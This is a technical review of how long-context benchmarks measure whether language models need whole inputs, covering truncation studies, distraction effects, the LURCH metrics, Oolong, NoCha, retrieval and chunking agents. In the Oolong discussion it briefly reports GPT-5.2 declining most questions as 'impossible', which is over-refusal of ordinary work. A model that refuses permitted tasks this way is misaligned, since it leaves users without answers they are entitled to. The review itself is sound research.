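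A task can look local because the model already remembers the text. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on about 100 questions from each of several benchmarks on novels, giving it no text, the best passage, or the twenty passages most relevant to the question and its answer. On multiple-choice questions from InfBench, GPT-4o scored 77% with no text, 84% with one passage and 85% with twenty. It needed little help from the book, so the similar scores with one and twenty passages don't show that one passage contains enough evidence. On DetectiveQA, which uses detective novels, the scores were 50.5%, 55.2% and 73.3%, so the evidence there apparently lay in several passages.

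Memorized knowledge helps models less on some newer benchmarks. In *MGAL* (2026), average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31 without the document, and the questions that models could still answer tended to concern well-known facts, such as the 2030 target for malaria.

Withholding the text doesn't catch every use of memory, because a model sometimes has to see the text to recognise it. While testing *LCM* (2026), a system for managing what a model keeps in its context, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to count the questions of one type in a 131,000-token text. The model recognised the public data set the questions came from and matched all 3,182 questions against labels it remembered. The researchers left such runs unscored.

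### Two ways to remove three quarters of an input

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shortened the same inputs in two ways, to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length. The first way drops the middle. If the input has L tokens and α is the share to keep, it keeps the first αL/2 tokens and the last αL/2. At 25%, the 50-page annual report would be cut to its first 6.25 pages and its last 6.25. It would keep the signature on page 50 but lose the staffing figure on page 25, one of the three regional managers, and both tables for the budget question.

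Dropping the middle of the input is common practice. *LongBench v2* does this to any input that is too long for the model. The ten open models it tested accept 128,000 tokens, and 108 of its 503 inputs have more than 128,000 words.

Arjmandi's second way identifies the evidence first and drops only other text. Each of the four benchmarks needed its own method:

- **BABILong** scatters short statements about four people, who move between six places and carry objects, through the text of old books. The questions ask where someone or something is or was, and depend on one, two or three of the statements. A search pattern made from the fixed list of names, places, objects and verbs finds the statements. Arjmandi checked that it matched every sentence in the versions without book text, then kept all the statements and shortened the book text between them.
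- **GraphWalks** gives the model a long list of links, each leading from one node to another, and asks which nodes a search of a given depth finds from a given start. If the search starts at A and may take two steps, and A links to B, then B's own links matter. A link from X matters only if the search can get to X. Arjmandi ran the search, kept every link that leaves a node within its range, and confirmed on all 550 problems that the correct answer stayed the same after the cut.
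- **MRCR v2** asks for the reply to one of several identical requests in a long conversation. Arjmandi kept all of these requests with their replies, along with the opening message and the final question.
- **Oolong** asks for the most or least frequent label in a list. Every item is evidence, so there is nothing to drop safely. Arjmandi instead recalculated the correct answer for the items that remained.

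Arjmandi tested three Claude models (Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5) on all four benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 on only the first two. The table gives the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the input is cut to 25% of its full length.

| Benchmark and number of inputs | Text removed | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BABILong, 240 | Middle | −0.138 | −0.175 | −0.433 | −0.613 |
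| | Distractors only | +0.083 | +0.104 | +0.008 | +0.017 |
| GraphWalks, 50 | Middle | −0.352 | −0.427 | −0.407 | −0.397 |
| | Distractors only | +0.083 | 0.000 | −0.041 | +0.040 |
| MRCR v2, 50 | Middle | −0.088 | −0.655 | −0.565 | Not tested |
| | Distractors only | +0.198 | −0.112 | −0.060 | Not tested |
| Oolong, 110 | Middle | −0.055 | 0.000 | −0.045 | Not tested |
| | None identified | −0.045 | +0.018 | +0.027 | Not tested |

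Removing the middle of the BABILong inputs cut GPT-5.5's score from 0.921 to 0.308, while removing only book text left it at about 0.95. Removing the middle made most of the questions unanswerable. Cutting the inputs to 25% of their length preserved all the statements in only 0.8% of them, and even the mildest cut, to 75%, did so in only 7.9%. On GraphWalks, a correct search was still possible in 26% of the problems. Better models lost more on BABILong because they started with higher scores, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much context a task needs.

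Removing the distractors raised the small models' scores on BABILong, Sonnet's from 0.325 to 0.429 and Haiku's from 0.196 to 0.279. Both gains are statistically significant, but Haiku's scores are hard to interpret. Guessing among the six places would score about 0.17, but Haiku scored 0.058 when the middle of the input was removed, so it was probably declining to answer or answering in the wrong format.

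On MRCR v2, Sonnet's score fell by 0.112 even though the truncated input supposedly kept the evidence. Arjmandi suspects that the surrounding conversation helped in ways the definition of evidence left out. The method's weak point is that when a score falls after a supposedly harmless cut, either the evidence was incomplete or the cut did some other damage.

Oolong was meant as a control, because higher scores from the evidence-keeping method on a task without distractors would have cast doubt on its gains elsewhere. None of the six score changes was significant. But both versions apparently removed items in the same way and used the same corrected answers, so a tie was almost certain and the control is weak.

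The study has a single author and used one random selection of inputs, with only 50 each for GraphWalks and MRCR v2. All four benchmarks are artificial, and their inputs are shorter than the models' maximum input length, with a median of about 7,000 tokens for BABILong and 68,000 for GraphWalks. A quarter of the BABILong inputs contained no book text, so the second cut had nothing to remove from them. These limitations could not plausibly explain the contrast between the two cuts, which is large in every model on both main benchmarks, but the small gains from removing distractors are less secure.

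### What a surviving score shows

Suppose a model answers the question about water losses and repair budgets as well from a quarter of the annual report as from all of it, because the cut kept the tables on pages 12 and 38. The result shows that the 37 or so pages removed were unnecessary, but not that the evidence is in one place, since the two tables are 26 pages apart in the original.

GraphWalks is the clearest real case. The links that matter can be anywhere in the list, and the model must find each one before it knows which to look for next. Yet scores barely changed when Arjmandi removed three quarters of the text. At the median length, the remaining quarter is about 17,000 tokens, so a model with a reach of a few hundred tokens might fail on it.

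Choosing the right links also required running the search, which is the task itself. A search tool without access to the answer would have to run the same search or keep much more of the list. Arjmandi treats the results as an upper limit on what such a tool could achieve by removing text.

On Oolong, truncation can leave scores intact for a different reason. Every item counts toward the answer, but in 73% of the lists the correct answer for the remaining quarter was the same as for the whole list, just as polling a quarter of the voters is usually enough to identify the winner. Without the recalculated answers, most of the list would have seemed irrelevant. A cut that doesn't change the score may have removed either distractors or redundant evidence.

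A score that stays flat after truncation doesn't show that distractors are harmless either. On BABILong questions that depend on two statements, Opus scored 0.90 without any book text, 0.40 in texts of 32,000 tokens, and 0.35 after the evidence-keeping cut to about 8,000 tokens. Each group had only 20 questions, but the drop from 0.90 to 0.35 is too large for chance. Apparently the first few thousand tokens of padding were enough to lower the score, and removing the other three quarters of the text didn't raise it.

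### Length without a long-range dependency

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, studied this damage by putting irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and its question. They used short problems in school maths, exam knowledge and programming, plus an exercise in adding up three of 50 listed variables. They also asked the models to repeat the facts and the question word for word, and counted only exact copies as correct.

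Llama-3.1-8B repeated 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly when padding brought them to 30,000 tokens, as many as at their original length. Its accuracy on the same problems nevertheless dropped by 24.2%. The team then removed possible causes one at a time:

- With blank spaces in place of the irrelevant essays, accuracy still fell in every task for both small open models, Llama and Mistral-7B.
- With the spaces moved in front of the facts, so that these sat right beside the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%.
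- With the padding masked, so that the models could attend only to the facts and the question, Llama's score on the sums went from 97% to 47% at 30,000 tokens, and its score on the exam questions from 62.8% to 41.7%.

In the masked version, the model sees the same tokens as in the short problem, and only their position numbers differ. Du and colleagues link the drop to a bias towards certain positions that models acquire in training.

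The word "perfect" in their title may overstate the result. The models repeated the facts in one run and solved the problem in another, so they may not have looked up every fact when they weren't asked to. Larger models' scores also dropped less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o kept a perfect score on the sums and lost 7 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found a related effect in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Putting a long piece of Shakespeare in front of 400 olympiad maths problems lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b, from 72.7% to 67.0% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models' working still identified the task correctly and labelled the plays as irrelevant, but it was much shorter, about half as long for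 gpt-oss-120b. Most of the missing text was the checking that normally follows a first answer.

After the models finished their working, the researchers told them to check everything again. Gemma recovered to 68.3% with the plays still in its context and to 71.8% with them removed. Since the working was the same both times, the plays had made the checking itself less effective.

All of these problems are local, because the evidence is one short passage. In the version where Du and colleagues put the facts beside the question, and in the Shakespeare experiment, the model doesn't even have to connect distant parts of the input. A model can therefore do worse on a long input even when the task has no long-range dependency.

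The effect may be small in the strongest recent models, at least at very long lengths. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 fell from 44.2% to 42.0% when visual puzzles were padded with other, unsolved puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. With solved puzzles as padding, Claude Opus 5 fell from 87.6% at 251,000 tokens to 86.0% at 733,000. All five changes measured were declines, but none was significant. *GraphNIAH* (2026) similarly found no significant change between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, though Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, while GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%.

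Neither experiment includes a short version. Much of the loss that Du and colleagues measured came within the first 7,000 tokens, so a test that starts at 99,000 could miss a similar loss.

### Controls for a test of context size

When a score barely changes with input length, the cause is hard to identify without controls. In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), a benchmark that combines past conversations with long documents, a system that read 60,000 tokens scored 0.323, while one that read 4,096 scored 0.317. The paper attributes this to models overlooking text in the middle of long inputs. The scores are equally consistent with most of the evidence being in the first 4,096 tokens, or with questions that neither system could answer however much text it read.

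Five changes to the input would help separate such explanations. In each row, the questions and the model are the same as for the full input.

| Version of the input | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| No document, only the question | How much of the score comes from memory or guessing |
| Evidence replaced by irrelevant text of the same length | Whether the task needs that evidence, with length held constant |
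| Distractors removed, evidence kept in its original order | Whether length or distraction lowers the score |
| Only the best single passage | Whether the task is local |
| Full length, but all the evidence moved next to the question | Whether distance lowers the score |

Arjmandi tested the third version but not the others. Dropping the middle changes both the length and the evidence, while replacing the evidence would change only the evidence. The single-passage version is the one that distinguishes InfBench from DetectiveQA, and its score should be compared with the no-document score.

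Comparisons between tasks also need matched lengths. The programming tasks in *ProgramDistill* (2026) require different numbers of interdependent repairs, and agents read longer contexts and score lower as the number rises. To test whether length explained the lower scores, *ProgramDistill* compared runs with similar prompt sizes, and tasks with more repairs were still harder.

The model must also be able to do the task from the evidence alone. If it can't, changing the rest of the input can't show what the task needs, and human readers, as in LAMBADA, are a better test. Both approaches take work. Arjmandi had to write a separate procedure for each benchmark, all of them artificial texts whose structure shows where the evidence is, and Paperno and colleagues paid an average of $1.24 for each 75-token passage they kept.

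## Tasks whose evidence is scattered across the input

Unlike Arjmandi's artificial texts, a novel or a set of company accounts has no structure that shows where the evidence is, so researchers long relied on judgement to decide how much of the text a question requires and how far apart the required parts are. The spread of evidence matters to the dispute over locality because, if nearly every question about a long document can be answered from one passage, that would largely explain the good scores of local models.

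### Sorting tasks by judgement

In their 2024 survey, Goldman and colleagues sorted long-context data sets into four groups, by whether scope and dispersion were low or high. Their idea of dispersion includes both distance and how hard the information is to find, which increases if the wording obscures it or the document states it only once. Their example of a question high in both scope and dispersion, again about the Wikipedia entry for New York City, is what makes the city prominent on the world stage. The reasons are spread throughout the article and look much like its other facts.

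The survey's conclusion that few tasks combine a large scope with high dispersion needs some qualification, since 18 entries in its table do. But 15 of them are summarisation data sets, and even those for summarising books have texts of no more than 20,000 tokens. Summaries are also hard to grade because they are long and judging them is subjective, as Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Oolong*. The field lacked a task with a very long input, evidence in many places and a short answer that a program could check.

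Some of the placements Goldman and colleagues made by judgement also look doubtful. They rate the citation task from Long Range Arena high on both scope and dispersion, although a network that sees 25 bytes at a time comes within a point of the best model on it. They describe finding the most common words in a text as a task of large scope and low dispersion, but their table lists the two RULER tasks of that kind as small in scope and high in dispersion.

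### Scope, dispersion and depth as numbers

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, replaced these judgements with formulas. (This is a different Qin from the one who studied long-range transformers in 2022.) Suppose an input has L tokens and its evidence consists of N separate passages, the i-th running from token a_i to token b_i. Let S be the total length of the passages and H the distance from the start of the first to the end of the last:

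S = Σ (b_i − a_i + 1), H = b_N − a_1 + 1

scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Scope is the share of the input that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.

Suppose an input of 100,000 tokens contains two 200-token passages of evidence, starting at tokens 10,000 and 60,000. The evidence totals 400 tokens, so the scope is 0.4%. H, the span from the first evidence token to the last, is 50,200 tokens, of which 49,800 are not evidence. The whole input has 99,600 tokens that are not evidence, so the dispersion is 49,800 / 99,600 = 0.5. The dispersion would be 0 if the passages were next to each other and 1 if one opened the input and the other closed it.

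The formula doesn't measure what lies between the two ends. A third passage at token 35,000 would leave the dispersion at almost exactly 0.5, though a reader would have to find one more passage. Dispersion is also relative to the length of the input, so 0.5 means a gap of about 50,000 tokens here but only 500 in a text of 1,000 tokens, which a modest attention window would cover. The formula also leaves out the obscure wording and lack of repetition that Goldman and colleagues had included. A question that requires the first author of each of 20 papers has a high dispersion, yet the names are easy to find because they are always in the same place in each paper.

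Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent operations leading from the evidence to the answer, where an operation might be looking up a fact or comparing two numbers. To say which of two films came out first, a reader looks up both release years and compares them. The depth is 2, because neither lookup depends on the other and so they count as one step. Asking about ten films would require more lookups, but the depth would still be 2.

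In the water company's annual report, naming the three regional managers has a depth of 1. The depth of the question about leaks and repair budgets is less clear. A reader could look up the leakage figures, pick out the worst region, look up that region's budget and spending, and compare the two, for a depth of 4. A reader who took notes on both tables at the start could answer it with a depth of 3. The depth therefore depends partly on the method the annotator has in mind.

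### Where the evidence lies in 6,550 questions

To apply these measures, the team built a benchmark called LURCH from existing benchmarks. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 from 17. They selected English questions about naturally occurring texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and removed sources that mainly test finding a single fact. They also removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the text. DocFinQA (financial reports), HotpotQA (Wikipedia articles) and SciTrek (collections of scientific papers) supply 71% of the remaining questions.

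Some sources came with marked evidence. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted passages that might help, and the team expanded each to its full paragraph or table. Gemini 3.7 Flash then tried to answer each question three times from those passages alone, and the team kept the question only if all three answers were correct. The same model listed the reasoning steps, which the team used to calculate depth.

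The median input has 103,000 tokens, or about 258 pages. The median scope is 0.66%, which is roughly 680 tokens, or less than two pages. Only 11% of the questions have all their evidence in one block. Among the rest, the median dispersion is 0.39. Of all the questions, 65% have a depth of at least 2.

The team chose sources that test multi-step reasoning and threw out the ones that don't. That selection is the most obvious reason the 11% figure doesn't show that nine in ten questions about long documents in general need evidence from more than one place.

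The annotation also pushes the figure down. The prompt told Gemini to extract any sentence that was "even tangentially related". The later check shows that the passages together are enough to answer the question, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show each one is necessary. A single unnecessary passage can change the result completely. If only the first passage in the example above were needed, the true dispersion would be 0, but the formula would still give 0.5. For HotpotQA, which makes up a quarter of the benchmark, the evidence is the entire original short input, to which other researchers had appended full Wikipedia articles. The position of the evidence there probably depends more on how they lengthened the inputs than on the questions.

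But the same check also narrows LURCH's scope. A question passes only if a model can answer it from extracted passages, so questions that depend on a little from every page are likely to fail. This is partly why the evidence for LURCH's questions comes in small, separable pieces.

### How much scattering lowers scores

The team gave the full inputs to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, three times each. The average score was about 85%. A regression then estimated the effect of each property with the others held fixed:

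expected score = σ(task + model + β₁ length + β₂ scope + β₃ dispersion + β₄ depth)

σ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. "Task" and "model" are constants that account for differences in task difficulty and model quality, and the four properties enter as logarithms. The table gives the predicted change in score, in percentage points, between a question at the 25th percentile of its own task and one at the 75th.

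| Property | Change in score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

All four factors lower the score, but none by much. The figure for depth is too low because in eight of the 17 tasks the questions at both percentiles have the same depth, so they add a change of zero. In the other nine, the score falls by 3.02 points for depth, 2.12 for length and 0.77 for dispersion. Dispersion has the smallest effect of the four whether or not those eight tasks are counted. Not every model follows the average, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with a larger scope.

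According to the abstract, performance "degrades sharply" with length when the evidence is dispersed and stays relatively stable when it is localised. The measured difference is much smaller than this wording suggests. The next table gives the change in score when the input grows from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length within a task.

| Property | Change when the property is low | Change when it is high | Difference |
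| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | −0.75 | −1.64 | −0.90 |
| Dispersion | −1.13 | −2.01 | −0.88 |
| Depth | −1.16 | −1.82 | −0.66 |

Longer inputs lower scores on scattered questions by nearly twice as much as on localised ones, but the difference is less than one point, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.45. The difference for depth could be zero. The design may have kept the measured effects small. For two thirds of the questions, doubling the input length would take it outside the range found in that task. No input is shorter than 32,000 tokens, so losses at shorter lengths, like those Du and colleagues measured, would not appear.

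Score gaps are larger when the properties coincide. Questions low in both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above the average for their task and model, and questions high in both scored 2.9 points below. The 164 questions that were above the median on all three properties, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below average. Adding up the separate effects predicts most of this. The lowest-scoring group, at 8.0 points below average, combined high dispersion with deep reasoning, but 62% of its questions came from SciTrek. Without SciTrek, the score gap between deep-reasoning and shallow-reasoning questions with scattered evidence shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.8.

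These associations come from existing questions rather than from experiments that moved the evidence, so something else about the scattered questions could make them harder. The measurements are also noisy, since a second annotator, GPT-5.6 Terra, agreed with Gemini on depth in only 65.6% of cases. Random errors like these usually make effects look smaller, so the true effects may be larger than those in the tables. Even so, adding scope, dispersion and depth to a regression that already included the task, model and length reduced its prediction error by only 0.58%, and the task a question came from was far more informative.

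LURCH also gave every model the whole input and didn't test any of them on only the best single passage, which would be the most direct comparison for judging locality. The results show that current models handle scattered evidence fairly well, at least when it amounts to a page or two.

### Counting across a whole list

Other researchers designed tasks to use most of the input. *ETHIC* (2024) defines information coverage as the proportion of the input that a query requires, which is close to scope, and offers 1,986 questions on books, debates, medicine and law that are meant to have high coverage. According to Qin, Barker and colleagues, ETHIC relies on a model's judgement of which chunks of text are potentially necessary. A chunk can be relevant without being necessary, particularly when several make the same point, so a question with high coverage may still be answerable from a small part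 of the text. LURCH's filters left only five questions from ETHIC, too few to keep.

Oolong, a benchmark by Bertsch and colleagues, more plausibly requires the whole input. Its artificial half, Oolong-synth, joins short items such as text messages or reviews, each with a date and a user ID. Each item belongs to a class, such as spam or not spam, but the labels are hidden. The questions are about which class is most common, how many items a class has, or whether a class became more frequent after a certain date. Inputs run from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. A wrong count earns partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so being off by one scores 0.75 and being off by ten scores 0.06.

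Each item in Oolong-synth is easy to classify on its own, and the benchmark excludes items that two ordinary models both got wrong. Most models nevertheless scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens when it appeared in 2025. Scores have since risen. On 50 questions with inputs of that length, *LongHarness Bench* (2026) reports 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol when it reads the whole input directly, and 70 to 86% when software lets the same model work through the input as an agent. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still lists Oolong-synth among the tests that frontier models have not saturated, and RULER among those they have.

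A model could estimate the answer from a sample, which would often work for the most common label, as Arjmandi's cuts showed. The scoring rule makes this shortcut less effective for exact counts. A model could also remember the labels, because the items come from public data sets. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label beside every item, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was no larger for long inputs than for short ones. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in selecting and adding up the items, and remembered labels would not help a model much if it had to count internally.

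This makes Oolong-synth an unusual long-range task. The evidence spans the whole input, but a model can classify each item separately and ordinary code can add up the results. The researchers concede that this would work in theory. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) raised GPT-5's score from 59% to 81% with a similar method.

They address that objection with Oolong-real, which uses transcripts of a televised game of Dungeons & Dragons. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and the correct answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. A spell may come up for many turns, return after a long digression or be undone later, so the text does not divide neatly into items. Episodes average 55,000 tokens, and the longest inputs have 24 episodes.

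Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules of the game, which raised its score by 3.5 points to 62.3, so missing background knowledge explains little of its difficulty. They also tested an agent that used GPT-5 to search the transcript by keyword. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading one episode in full, and 18 points lower with two episodes. This is good evidence against simple search, though the agent had only five steps to collect dozens of details. It is weaker evidence about systems that read the text piece by piece. The fans' statistics are also public, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

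Models can score low on Oolong because they leave questions unanswered, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model failed to connect distant text. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit while reasoning and returned no answer to 64% of the Oolong-synth questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, often responding that the task was impossible, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 answered 52.8% of its attempted questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for GPT-5, but gave less than half as many correct answers overall.

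Answering Oolong-synth questions takes nearly every line of the input and answering Oolong-real questions takes far fewer, yet many models score about the same on both at the same length. If the amount of relevant text were the main source of difficulty, Oolong-synth should be clearly harder. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that much of the loss in performance comes from models' general weakness on long inputs.

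### Claims about whole novels

Following a plot is closer than counting to what people mean by understanding a long text. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked people who had read recent novels to write claims about them. Their benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books that average 127,000 tokens. One claim in each pair is true and the other is a slightly altered, false version. A model sees the book with one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

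One true claim is that a character named Emily was pregnant with John's child when she disappeared in 1966. The chapters set in 1966 leave two possible fathers. Much later, in the present day, John tells a young woman that he is her grandfather, and the reader knows by then that her mother was Emily's baby. No single passage establishes that John is the father, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim on the grounds that the text never names him as such.

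Readers of eight of the books judged how much of the text was needed for each of 121 pairs. The table gives their answers and the share of pairs that models got right. "Whole book" covers six commercial models from 2024. In the last two columns, GPT-4o received only the excerpts, about 285 words each, that a keyword search ranked highest.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
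| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The book as a whole | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

The models did worst on the claims that readers thought needed the whole book. When new readers checked 152 single claims, they agreed with the original labels on 97.4%. GPT-4o, the best model, judged about 77% of single claims and 55.8% of pairs correctly. These models are old, so the human result is more durable evidence that the books contain the information needed to judge the claims.

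When given fifty excerpts chosen by keyword, about 17% of a book on average, GPT-4o got 51.0% of a common set of pairs right, against 58.2% with the full text. On the claims said to need the whole book, it got 41% right with the excerpts, which matches the average of the six models with the full text. The evidence for those claims may be scattered but small in scope, as in Emily's case, where a few scenes from different chapters are enough. But GPT-4o still got most of those pairs wrong, so the result can't show that a sixth of the book would be enough for a better reader.

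Five excerpts are about 1.4% of a book. With so little text, GPT-4o called most claims false, so the 25% expected from even guessing is too high a baseline. A model that accepted claims at random as rarely as GPT-4o did would get about 17% of pairs right. GPT-4o got 28.2% right over the full benchmark, so some claims could evidently be decided from a few paragraphs. On the 58 pairs said to need the whole book, it got 25.9%, which is too close to 17% to show whether any of those could be decided that way.

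Memorization is a smaller worry. All but four of the novels were chosen from 2023 and 2024 to keep them out of the training data of the models tested, though later models may well have been trained on them. *CLIPPER* (2025) used pairs of the same kind for 479 older books, which were probably in models' training data, and found that this exposure did not affect the baseline models' scores.

Extra text can lower NoCha scores even when the evidence isn't scattered. Four of the books are short-story collections, in which each claim can be judged from a single story. Karpinska and colleagues gave models either that story, about 21,000 tokens, or the whole collection, about 129,000. Claude 3 Opus lost as much as 44.5 points with the whole collection, while the Gemini models barely changed. A low score on a full novel can therefore come from distraction as well as from a failure to combine distant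 scenes. The breakdown by evidence partly separates these two causes. All three groups of claims come with a whole book, so length doesn't explain the 18-point gap between the first and last groups. The gap could still reflect how hard the claims are, since a claim about a character's motives is usually harder to judge than one about a date.

### How often one passage is enough

NoCha gives the most useful estimate of how common such questions are, because its readers judged directly how much evidence was needed. Even among claims written to test understanding of entire novels, 52% needed at most one passage. The sample is only 121 pairs from eight books, so the true share in the benchmark could easily be ten points higher or lower.

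Scattered evidence appears to be rarer where researchers did not set out to find it. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed 24,100 chains of reasoning from nine data sets in which a model checks a claim against a source text. Most of the reasoning consisted of finding a statement that directly supports or contradicts the claim, and combining several sentences was uncommon. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the chains, and another model might have combined sentences more often, but the pattern matches Goldman and colleagues' finding that most tasks have a small scope.

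These figures describe benchmarks, and benchmark designers have reason to prefer questions with one clear source, which are easier to write and check. Bertsch and colleagues argue that people bring aggregation problems to language models, such as finding trends in thousands of customer conversations, and seldom break them up first. The studies they cite for this are about how people write prompts, and don't show what share of the questions people ask about long documents have answers spread across more than one place.

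## Reading long inputs in short pieces

The median question in LURCH requires less than two pages of an input about 258 pages long. If that text is scattered, a model can combine it by attending to the whole input, but there are other ways. Software can pick out likely passages before the model reads anything, split the text among several copies of the model, or let one model search the text and take notes. These methods differ in how much information they can carry from one passage to another.

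### Retrieving passages

Most retrieval systems use a separate embedding model to find passages for the language model. Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, use one language model for both jobs. They leave its weights unchanged and train fewer than 500,000 additional numbers. The system handles a question about a long text as follows:

1. Software cuts the text into passages of about 140 tokens. The model processes each passage separately, and the system averages its internal vectors from one intermediate layer into seven vectors per passage.
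2. A keyword search picks five likely passages. The model reads these, then the question, then 64 special tokens trained for this purpose. The system averages the model's internal vectors at the special tokens into four query vectors.
3. The system scores every passage by matching each query vector q with the most similar passage vector k and adding up the four matches: score = Σ_a max_b (q_a · k_b).
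4. The model reads the text of the highest-scoring passages, in their original order, and answers.

On NoLiMa, where the model must find a planted fact that shares no keywords with the question, accuracy at 128,000 tokens was 24.8% with retrieval and 1.0% when the same model read everything. On LV-Eval question-answering tasks with 256,000 words, F1 rose from 49.97 to 54.66. Giving the model more passages helped at first and then hurt, because the extra ones were distractors. Distractors the retriever picked did more harm than random ones, presumably because they resembled the evidence.

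Retrieval is harder when one piece of evidence determines what to look for next. Kinderman and colleagues also searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for questions that depend on several of them, and counted a success only if the top ten results included all the evidence. The best version succeeded on 73.2% of HotpotQA questions but only 14.4% of those in MuSiQue, a harder set. One model answered 47.5% of MuSiQue questions exactly when given the right passages, 16.9% with passages it retrieved itself, and 6.8% with none, so much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence.

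The keyword search in step 2 partly makes up for this. Without its five passages, the success rate on HotpotQA dropped from 72.9% to 56.7%, probably because those passages often name the person or place that the next passage is about. A single round of retrieval can follow only a short chain of passages this way. Kinderman and colleagues limit their long-text experiments to questions that need little evidence, and say that selecting a few passages cannot solve tasks that draw on a large part of the input.

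### Answering chunk by chunk

Another method is to read the whole input in separate chunks. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split inputs of 128,000 tokens into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. A "planner" model rewrites the task as instructions for the other models, "worker" models each read one chunk, and a "manager" model combines the workers' answers without seeing the text.

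The workers' instructions affect whether the manager can find the right answer. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, one chunk contains 3 and 8, and another contains 5 and 9. If each worker returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 8 and 9 and can't recover the right answer, 5. The planner avoids this by asking each worker for the two smallest numbers in its chunk.

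Xu and colleagues express the share of the ideal score that such a system keeps as a product:

share kept = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

Here ρ_task reflects the loss from splitting the text, even with perfect workers and the best possible manager. ρ_agg reflects the real manager's mistakes, and ρ_model reflects the workers' mistakes. If the three were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the system would keep 65% of the score. The researchers can't measure the factors separately, so they infer which one dominates from how the score changes with chunk size.

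The table compares reading the whole input with the best chunk size for each task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, chunks | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, chunks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up a value in a list | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
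| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Chunking won on five of the six tasks, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The tables show scores for up to seven chunk sizes, and the best of those scores will be partly due to luck. These 2024 models were also unusually bad at long inputs. The stronger GPT-4o looked up every value correctly when given the whole list.

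Xu and colleagues treat the script task as the case where chunks depend on each other too much to be processed separately. The model must work out who a character is from how people talk to and about them, and a worker that reads only one scene may never see the character's name. Llama's accuracy supports this reading, since it rose from 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 0.17 with chunks of 64,000. But accuracy was still only 0.18 with the whole script, so the experiment doesn't show that a long context solves the task.

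Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens did not help. With 16,000-token chunks, Llama's score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and its score on scripts stayed at 0.07. Like the window overlap in Xiong and colleagues' encoders, shared text can restore a sentence split between chunks but can't connect distant scenes.

### An agent that searches and takes notes

The most flexible method lets the model decide what to read next. Belcak and colleagues test it most thoroughly, using contexts of about 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, which they define as short. Their main motive is cost. They estimate that, on three large open-weight models, generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

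Their agent works through a long input in this way:

1. Software stores the input as text files and gives the model the question and the file names.
2. The model issues one command at a time. It can search for a word, which returns the matching lines, or open a window of at most 8,000 characters, about five pages.
3. Each command and its result are added to the context. When the context passes a threshold, for example 12,000 tokens, the model must stop and write a recap with the evidence so far, its location, what has failed and what remains to be done.
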